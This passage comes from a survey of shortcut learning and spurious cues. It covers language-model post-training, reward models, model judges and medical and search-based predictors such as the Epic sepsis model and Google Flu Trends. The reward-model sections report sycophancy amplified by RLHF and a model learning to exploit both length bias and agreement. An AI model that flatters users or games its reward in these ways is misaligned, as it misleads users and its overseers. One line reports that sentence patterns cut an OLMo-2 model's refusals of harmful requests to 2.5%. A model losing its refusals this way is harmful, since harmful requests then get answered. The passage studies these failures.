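Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference to accuracy, so the model was not merely sensitive to wording. Using another fact type's pattern with the original wording cut accuracy by more than half. The pattern alone was not enough, since accuracy collapsed with random words. Greater size did not prevent the drop, as accuracy fell from 93% to 42% in a model with 1 billion weights and from 92% to 51% in one with 7 billion. The researchers created a perfect correlation in the added data, so these results show how easily a pretrained model can acquire the cue, not how often it already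 has one.

Shaib and colleagues have weaker evidence about finished models. They sorted prompt templates by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording, then reworded both groups. When classifying short messages as positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% with reworded versions of the templates that had worked and 36% with reworded versions of the others. Any model that is sensitive to wording would tend to show such a gap, whether or not it associates grammar with topic. The researchers also say they do not know whether GPT-4o was trained on these templates, and they tested no reasoning models.

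Sentence patterns can also affect safety training. Adding patterns from data that contained no refusals cut one OLMo-2 model's refusals of harmful requests from 40% to as little as 2.5%, although some other patterns increased refusals.

### Cues from post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and accidental features of a set can become triggers for that behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found behaviours triggered this way in Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

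They found these cases with an automated search that keeps generating prompts similar to those that have already caused failures, so its success rates don't show how often ordinary users see such behaviour. But the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. When the researchers reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, failure rates generally stayed in the tens of percent.

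The training data for the commercial models are secret, so Murray and colleagues looked for the causes in Tülu 3, an open model with published data. In one mathematics set, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a typesetting language, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. Many of that set's answers used a software library that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other questions without changing their meaning made the model use the library 50% more often and invent the library's output, which lowered accuracy.

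Another test presented 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction exercise. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. The new style hardly affected Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, so it was not confusing in itself. Tülu 3 had learned to give short answers to questions in that style.

The best causal evidence comes from changing the training data. Tülu 3 learned from about 250 examples to reject false premises, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane, but it also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples, or adding questions about true inventions, made such denials less common. A few hundred examples among 940,000 were enough to cause the problem, so even a large training set can have too few varied examples of a particular behaviour.

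### Irrelevant text and examples in the prompt

*Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) traces tests with irrelevant text to 2023, when researchers found that an extra sentence could substantially hurt performance on school mathematics. Later benchmarks also changed the wording or numbers. *DAGGER* (2026) shows that newer models resist distraction better, but not completely. It added irrelevant information to mathematics problems in Bengali, and the score of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models trained to reason at length lost 14.2 to 19.9 points while using about five times as much text per problem as standard models.

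These drops do not prove that the models use a shortcut. Most school problems require every number given, so training could reward the rule "use all the numbers". But a long or unfamiliar problem can also confuse a model that has not learned this rule. A cleaner test would check whether the wrong answers match those obtained by using the irrelevant number.

Longer reasoning can also give a model more chances to use a poor cue. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When the researchers made them reason for longer, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini became less accurate, while Qwen3-32B improved. Predictions shifted from study hours, a useful feature, towards sleep, activity and stress. When the models set their own reasoning length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

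Examples in a prompt act like a small training set, so they can also contain accidental correlations. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) comes close to testing whether models rely on such correlations. In its experiments, Llama-2 models received 16 worked examples, and the mathematics problems contained added irrelevant numbers. On complex problems, the larger models were better at ignoring these numbers. But the numbers did not predict the answers, so the experiment measures distraction more than shortcut learning, and the Llama-2 models date from 2023.

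### Reward models

Developers often train language models against a reward model, which gives each answer a score r that is meant to reflect its quality. The reward model learns from pairs of answers and judgements of which is better. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that answer 1 is preferred to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Any feature that accompanies preferred answers can raise the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several, including length, paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks.

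Length is only partly a spurious cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra text adds information, and that in one study the rise levelled off beyond about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Length becomes misleading when an answer gets longer without becoming more informative. Training a model to raise its score encourages this, because padding is often easier to produce than a better answer.

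Agreement with the user is a similar cue, and researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models only on questions where they gave the right answer the highest score when the user made no suggestion, so ignorance does not explain the result. All five still showed a statistically significant bias towards agreeing with users' wrong suggestions, though the bias was much smaller in the four newer models than in the older one.

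The bias can enter through the training labels even when the labeler is told to avoid it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers using Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. In an artificial test, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) paired the phrase "Yes, you are right." with correct answers in the training data. A simple reward model trained on this data had a worst-case accuracy of 47%, about the same as random scoring.

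Training against biased scores can turn a small preference into a common behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 agreeing answers with 64 correcting ones for each of many prompts containing a user's error. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on a significant share of the prompts.

The size of the effect depends on how far training lets the model move from its starting point. A common method maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures that distance. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If every agreeing answer scores Δ higher than every correcting one, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e^(Δ/β). With Δ/β = 2, a model that agreed with an error 20% of the time before training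 would do so 65% of the time afterwards. Real scores vary within each group, and training may not reach the optimum, so this calculation only illustrates the mechanism.

Removing one cue may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which a language model trained to exploit only length bias or only sycophancy also learned to exploit the other.

### Language models as judges

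Many developers also use a general language model as a judge to compare two answers. The order of the answers has nothing to do with their quality, so if swapping them changes the verdict, the judge has relied on a spurious cue. Position bias was the best-known fault of early model judges, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the five 2026 language models it tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average position bias of only 0.020 for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

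The evidence on length is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, while *Reliability without Validity* found an effect about a tenth the size reported by studies from around 2023. These results are compatible because a bias can be small but detectable, and because the second study used only one set of grading instructions.

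*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality better than a simple correlation can. When the extra text added nothing, a Llama model and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five models chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o were therefore responding to content, while the Llama and Gemini models also rewarded length itself.

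Current judges can still share other biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that the 2026 judges were affected by an answer's emotional tone and by appeals to authority. Some changes of tone reversed nearly every judge's verdict, while others reversed almost none. Combining several judges would do little to correct errors they share, just as ensembles did not help when all their networks relied on the same simple feature.

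### Does scale solve the problem?

The evidence that scale helps is strongest for familiar visual cues. In Rubinstein and colleagues' tests, a large CLIP model reached 83.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary network described earlier. CLIP had an advantage because it was not trained on the skewed Waterbirds images. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at rejecting misleading images, although ambiguous words and text inside pictures remained a problem. In CounterCount, larger models did better on edited images in every open model family except Gemma-3.

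On CounterAnimal, the largest LAION-2B model's accuracy dropped about half as much as the small one's between common and uncommon backgrounds. But the largest model also made about half as many errors on common backgrounds. The small model made 1.75 times as many errors on uncommon backgrounds as on common ones, and the largest made 1.85 times as many. By this measure, the larger model is more accurate on both but no less dependent on the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for overall accuracy in a different way and still found that size helped, so whether larger models depend less on the background is partly a matter of how one compares models of different accuracy.

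Filtering the training data helped more than adding to it. Increasing the LAION collection from 400 million to 2 billion images reduced the small CLIP model's drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while a filtered collection of 2 billion reduced it to 14.4. Agarwal and colleagues also credit curated data with reducing reliance on backgrounds, though some of the differences they measured were small. In their test with varied backgrounds, backgrounds caused about the same share of errors in the largest LAION-2B model (17.8%) as in a much smaller one (16.9%).

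Some biases grow with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that as Qwen2.5 models grew, false answers fell from 53% to 12%, but another measure, apparently of how often the models sided with a stated view, rose from 61% to 96%. Larger models can also do worse for reasons other than spurious cues. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined, and attributes this to overthinking.

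The claim that scale only moves the problem to rarer cues is therefore partly right. Web-scale data contain many waterbirds on land, which weakens the background as a cue, but very few four-eared rabbits. The earlier account of description length implies that if recall is always right, more data of the same kind never favours counting over recall. Other remaining cues, such as length and agreement, are common in everyday conversations. They enter through preference labels and post-training sets that are much smaller than the pretraining data. Adding web pages would not correct those labels, but a few well-chosen examples might. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found that larger models generally needed fewer corrective examples, and that even a bias that grows with model size can be corrected with few examples.

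## What failures have been seen in deployed systems?

Both spurious and corrupted features have caused failures on real data. The best-documented cases come from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's predictions with patients' later diagnoses. Some involve deployed products, such as the Epic sepsis model. Others, including the best-known chest X-ray cases, involve research models that failed on data from new hospitals.

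### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector as an example of a shortcut. It comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

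A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana (0.5 is chance). But ranking the two-site test images only by hospital would have scored 0.861. Within a single site, where recognising the hospital does not help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The network did no worse in Indiana than within either training site, so the drop came mainly from the two-site test overstating its ability to recognise pneumonia.

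A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the site, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the reliance by drawing equal numbers of patients from the two sites and varying only the pneumonia rate at each.

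| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC at the training sites | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the label, the network's performance rose at the training sites and fell in Indiana. The rise is better established than the fall, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and each score there has a margin of error of about 0.09.

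Training at a single hospital would not necessarily prevent this. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the images only when they looked through them by hand.

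### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers had rarely released their trained models, so the team built a representative model from the published descriptions and tested hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

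DeGrave and colleagues trained models on two collections and tested each model on both. The AUROC was about 0.99 on new images from the collection a model was trained on but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The second collection came from a single region of Spain, so drawing images from similar sources did not prevent the problem.

Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted text markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had far less effect. After the marker swap, the model still gave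 the positive image a probability of about 99%, so the marker was not the only feature it used.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap between collections. Simpler models had the same gap, so excess capacity did not explain it. The positive images in the first collection came mostly from publications and might have shown clearer disease, but the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

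Even the score on the other collection may overstate how much the models had learned about the disease. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a model could use it as a shortcut in either.

Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained networks to each recognise one possible shortcut. It found that image sharpness and contrast could reveal the label in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

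### Recent tests at other sites

Medical imaging models still tend to do worse on outside data. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested several models on two outside datasets, where their AUROC fell by an average of 0.12. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2025) reports that a model for finding the cause of a brain haemorrhage fell in accuracy from 0.79 to 0.65. Doctors who used the model still improved, so a model can remain useful after losing accuracy.

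*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six models, all of which did somewhat worse on outside data. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears. One fracture detector, trained on younger patients, raised many more false alarms in older ones.

These drops alone do not show that the models used shortcuts, because patients may differ in age or severity and hospitals may label the same image differently. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found a drop even within one institution, where a COVID-19 model's AUROC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second, mostly later set.

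### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. About 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis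 Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but the model would also miss more cases, and its AUROC would not change.

Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing records and set the onset at when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh argues that Epic's definition is less useful to hospitals and patients, though he does not call its analysis wrong.

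The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order is a good sign of sepsis in the records because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an alert based on that order gives them little new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, this order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

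A comparison model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. The table shows each model's AUROC.

| Predictions included | Epic model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Entire stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) quotes Jenna Wiens, a senior member of the team, who suspects that some of the model's data encode that suspicion.

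This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the comparison model's performance also fell, by 0.09, even though it used no orders. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so more than half of that fall could come from the difficulty of predicting earlier with less data. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues attribute the fall to both causes.

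The scoring method may also have lowered the AUROC. Each stay's score was its highest prediction before the cutoff. If patients without sepsis had later cutoffs, they had more chances to receive a high score, which could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model had some predictive value.

Epic responded, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. The model could do so despite a low AUROC, since an alert can prompt staff to act on a suspicion they already have. But the evidence is weak. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of only one study that suggests such a benefit. It compared deaths before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the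 apparent benefit may only reflect the hospital recording more mild cases afterwards.

### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. For predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

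This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicion. But the test's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out any patient whose sepsis went untreated. The new version's alerts were also live during the test and may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by running the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower it, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. They nevertheless conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. Another measure, which is higher when fewer of a model's highest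 scores are false alarms, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the lactate restriction. This suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so the fall in AUROC does not prove that the model relied on lactate orders.

The new version still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the analysis excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

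### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, used how often people searched for certain terms to estimate how many doctor visits in the United States were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived about two weeks late, so an accurate estimate from searches would have been valuable.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) analysed the errors of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from search queries. The system missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. After Google revised the system, it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, at one point by more than a factor of two. A simple forecast from the CDC's delayed figures had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends.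 Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data did add useful information.

According to Lazer and colleagues, the developers of Google Flu Trends chose from 50 million search terms to fit only 1,152 data points, so some terms were likely to match past flu seasons by chance or because they were also popular in winter. The developers removed terms about high school basketball for this reason, but the researchers think the system was still partly detecting winter rather than flu, which would explain why it missed a pandemic that began in spring.

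The second cause was a pair of changes to Google's search engine, which began suggesting related searches in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses for symptoms in 2012. Both changes could lead people to make more health searches without any increase in illness. Google still counted searches accurately, but the link between those counts and flu had changed, so in the terms used here the counts became spurious rather than corrupted. The evidence for this cause is indirect because Google never published the full list of search terms, so outsiders could not test each one.

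When Google Flu Trends gave an overestimate one week, it was more likely to give another the next week, so regular comparison with the CDC's figures could have corrected much of the problem. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Silent failures in data pipelines

A deployed predictor usually gets its features from other software, which other teams may change without knowing that the predictor depends on it. If a hospital's thermometers switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a normal temperature of 37 arrives as 98.6. The program keeps running because both are valid numbers, but the temperature now contributes more than two and a half times as much to a linear score.

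Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), engineers at Google, describe several such failures in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. In one, a shop replaces its old product numbers with new ones but keeps both as features, and the model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for those products get worse. In another, a team corrects a miscalibrated input. The model has learned to compensate for the error, so the correction makes its predictions worse, just as better vaccination records could harm the predictor that Zhou and colleagues imagined.

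Engineers seldom publish how much bad feature data has harmed a deployed system. *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide by Martin Zinkevich of Google, reports one case. A data table used by Google's app store had not been updated for six months, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%. Nobody had noticed the problem earlier because the system's performance had declined gradually.

Default values can hide a fault. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug that sets a feature to −1 for part of a system's traffic. The model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate. Because the system records its inputs to train the next model, the false values also enter the training data. Automatic checks can catch many such faults, but only if someone has specified what normal values look like.

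The same fault can crash one system and go unnoticed in another. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, produced duplicate entries in the list of features for its bot detector. According to the company's report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the list exceeded a fixed size limit and crashed the newer version of its software, which took many websites offline. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero without an error message, so websites that used the score to block bots could turn away real people.

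### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training or test data contain information about the label that the model would not have when making a prediction. For example, a hospital table might include a column for discharge medication. The column helps predict a diagnosis in old records, including those in a random held-out test set, but it is blank when a new patient arrives.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage that affected 294 papers in 17 fields. They use the term broadly enough to include errors such as having the same patient in both the training and test data. In one of their examples, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. They also re-examined studies reporting that complex models predict civil war much better than older statistical methods, and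 found that the advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

The antibiotics in the Epic model are a less clear case. An antibiotic order is available to the model as soon as a doctor enters it, so the model is not using information from the future. Kamran and colleagues still call this "label leakage", because the order reveals a judgement the model was supposed to anticipate. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem in X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the chest tube used to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. Testing only on untreated patients would expose this problem.

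### What case reports can show

A documented case shows that a failure can happen outside controlled tests, but not how often such failures happen. Researchers have more reason to investigate and publish a surprising failure than an uneventful success, while other failures go unpublished because nobody notices them or companies keep them private. The published cases could therefore make failures look more or less common than they are.

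Reviews of many models are less selective, but their results on outside data still come only from models that were tested on it, and these may differ from the rest. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* cites a review in which 81% of studies of radiology models found worse performance on outside data. It also cites an estimate that only 6% to 13% of papers on AI in medical imaging include a test on outside data.

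Results can also vary widely for a single product. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first Epic model found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Much of this range reflects the researchers' methods, since the lowest figure counts only predictions made before clinicians showed suspicion of sepsis, while the highest comes from a study that defined sepsis by billing codes. The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

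Most of these failures also had several causes. Mount Sinai's data had more pneumonia cases partly because many of its patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its labels included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Researchers can isolate one cause by changing it while holding the others fixed, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates and DeGrave and colleagues with text markers. Outsiders could not do this for Google Flu Trends because they had neither the model nor its full list of features.

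## How can over-reliance be found before a model is deployed?

An ordinary held-out test often can't reveal over-reliance, because the same training procedure can produce models that score equally well but depend on different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a procedure underspecified. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as a network's initial weights.

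The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images, chance would explain a spread of only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which copies would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

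The seed also affects reliance on spurious features. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how much the pronoun's gender affected each version's choice when one of the people was identified by a job, such as doctor or nurse. The correlation between this effect and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions followed gender patterns much more closely than others with similar accuracy.

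Colored MNIST differs because using colour improves the held-out score. An underspecified training procedure can also produce an equally accurate model that relies less on the cue, but the developer needs another test to identify that model. The test result applies only to the model tested, so each newly trained copy needs its own test, even if it is trained on the same data.

### Scrambling or deleting a feature

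The least demanding test of reliance requires only the trained model and some labelled test examples. The tester shuffles one feature's values among the examples, as Shah and colleagues did to measure randomised accuracy, or replaces them all with the feature's average. The resulting fall in accuracy measures how much the model relies on that feature. This measure can be badly wrong when one feature can substitute for another.

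Suppose the strong feature from the earlier worked example, which gives the right label 97.7% of the time, appears in two almost identical columns. The table below shows the accuracy of three linear models that weight these columns differently. Each model's weights add up to 2, so the models give almost the same score to every ordinary example.

| Weights on the two columns | Unaltered | First column scrambled | Second column scrambled | First column set to its average | Both scrambled together |
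|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 97.7% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 97.7% | 50% |
| 2 and 0 | 97.7% | 50% | 97.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 and −1 | 97.7% | 45.1% | 94.6% | 2.3% | 50% |

The last column shows that all three models depend completely on the duplicated feature. But with weights of 1 and 1, setting either copy of the feature to its average does no harm, because the other copy still gives the same prediction. With weights of 2 and 0, one copy appears essential and the other irrelevant. With weights of 3 and −1, scrambling the first copy makes the model worse than guessing, because it creates pairs of values that never occur together in real data.

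scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a page from the manual of a popular software library, gives a real example. A random forest classified breast tumours with about 97% accuracy, but scrambling any one feature lowered its accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The suggested remedy is to group the features that correlate strongly, keep one from each group and train again. The new model was also about 97% accurate, and scrambling its features gives more meaningful results. Those results describe the new model, however, and not the one the developer set out to check. Scrambling a whole group at once would test the original.

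Scrambling can also exaggerate a feature's importance. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated an outcome that depended on several features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, scrambling ranked these two above three other features with the same effect on the outcome, and often above one with a 20% larger effect. The cause is again impossible combinations, where a flexible model has no training data to guide it. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, scrambling the pregnancy values means testing the model on as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

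One alternative is to shuffle a feature only among examples with similar values of the features it correlates with. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that this method can greatly understate the importance of highly correlated features, and that it estimates the same quantity as removing the feature and retraining the model. Either method would give each of the duplicate columns a score near zero.

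*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that ordinary scrambling can give a positive score to a feature that adds no information but correlates with one that does, no matter how large the test set is. Such a score is a false alarm about whether the feature is informative, but it may correctly indicate that the model uses the feature.

When two columns are near-duplicates, whether to alter one or both depends on which fault the developer is worried about. If one column might fail while the other keeps working, altering that column alone shows how the model's predictions would change. If the quantity behind both columns might lose its link with the label, the developer should scramble them together, because both columns would be affected at once.

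### Editing only the suspected cue

A more direct test changes only the suspected cue in an input and compares the model's outputs before and after. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping text markers between X-rays. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) scores a network by the share of test examples where adding a pattern raises the probability of a particular label by more than a set amount. By this measure, networks can learn a spurious pattern from only one to three examples in a training set of 50,000 or more. A developer therefore can't rule out a cue just because it is rare in the training data.

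Testers can edit records as well as images. D'Amour and colleagues tested models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records by shifting the times of all entries and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by an amount that varied with the random seed. A model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary test data, so relying on it was unnecessary. The edits also changed some medically relevant information, since kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the removed blood tests contain information about a patient's health.

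Unintended changes are a greater problem when a tester uses an image generator, because the generator has learned correlations of its own. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that even minor edits requested in words can produce spurious changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of an edit that changes both hair colour and gender. If a tester used such an editor to change gender and see whether a blond-hair classifier relies on it, the result would be misleading, because the hair colour could change too, and that should change the classifier's answer.

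Someone also has to decide which cue to edit. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that such tests generally require expert knowledge of the task.

### Accuracy by group

A developer can calculate worst-group accuracy if the test data include a label for the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, did this for five networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 47% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. All five networks had an average accuracy between 83% and 86%, but their worst-group accuracy ranged from 12% to 42%.

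The original collection had no malignant lesions with a patch, so the researchers created that group by pasting patches into test images. One network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one. The patch accounts for about 20 points of the 47-point gap between this network's worst group and its average. Much of the rest probably reflects the network's general difficulty with malignant lesions, which made up only 12% of the training images.

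Group audits become impractical as the number of possible cues grows. Ten yes-or-no cues and two labels make 2,048 groups, many of which would have few test examples or none. Even a group of 180 examples, such as the blond men in the CelebA test set, gives an imprecise score.

### Automatic search for failing groups

Several methods search for groups of examples on which a model performs poorly, without anyone having identified those groups in advance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen amount, and whose members are similar enough for a person to see what they share. The search needs labelled examples from outside the training set, because large networks make almost no errors on their training examples.

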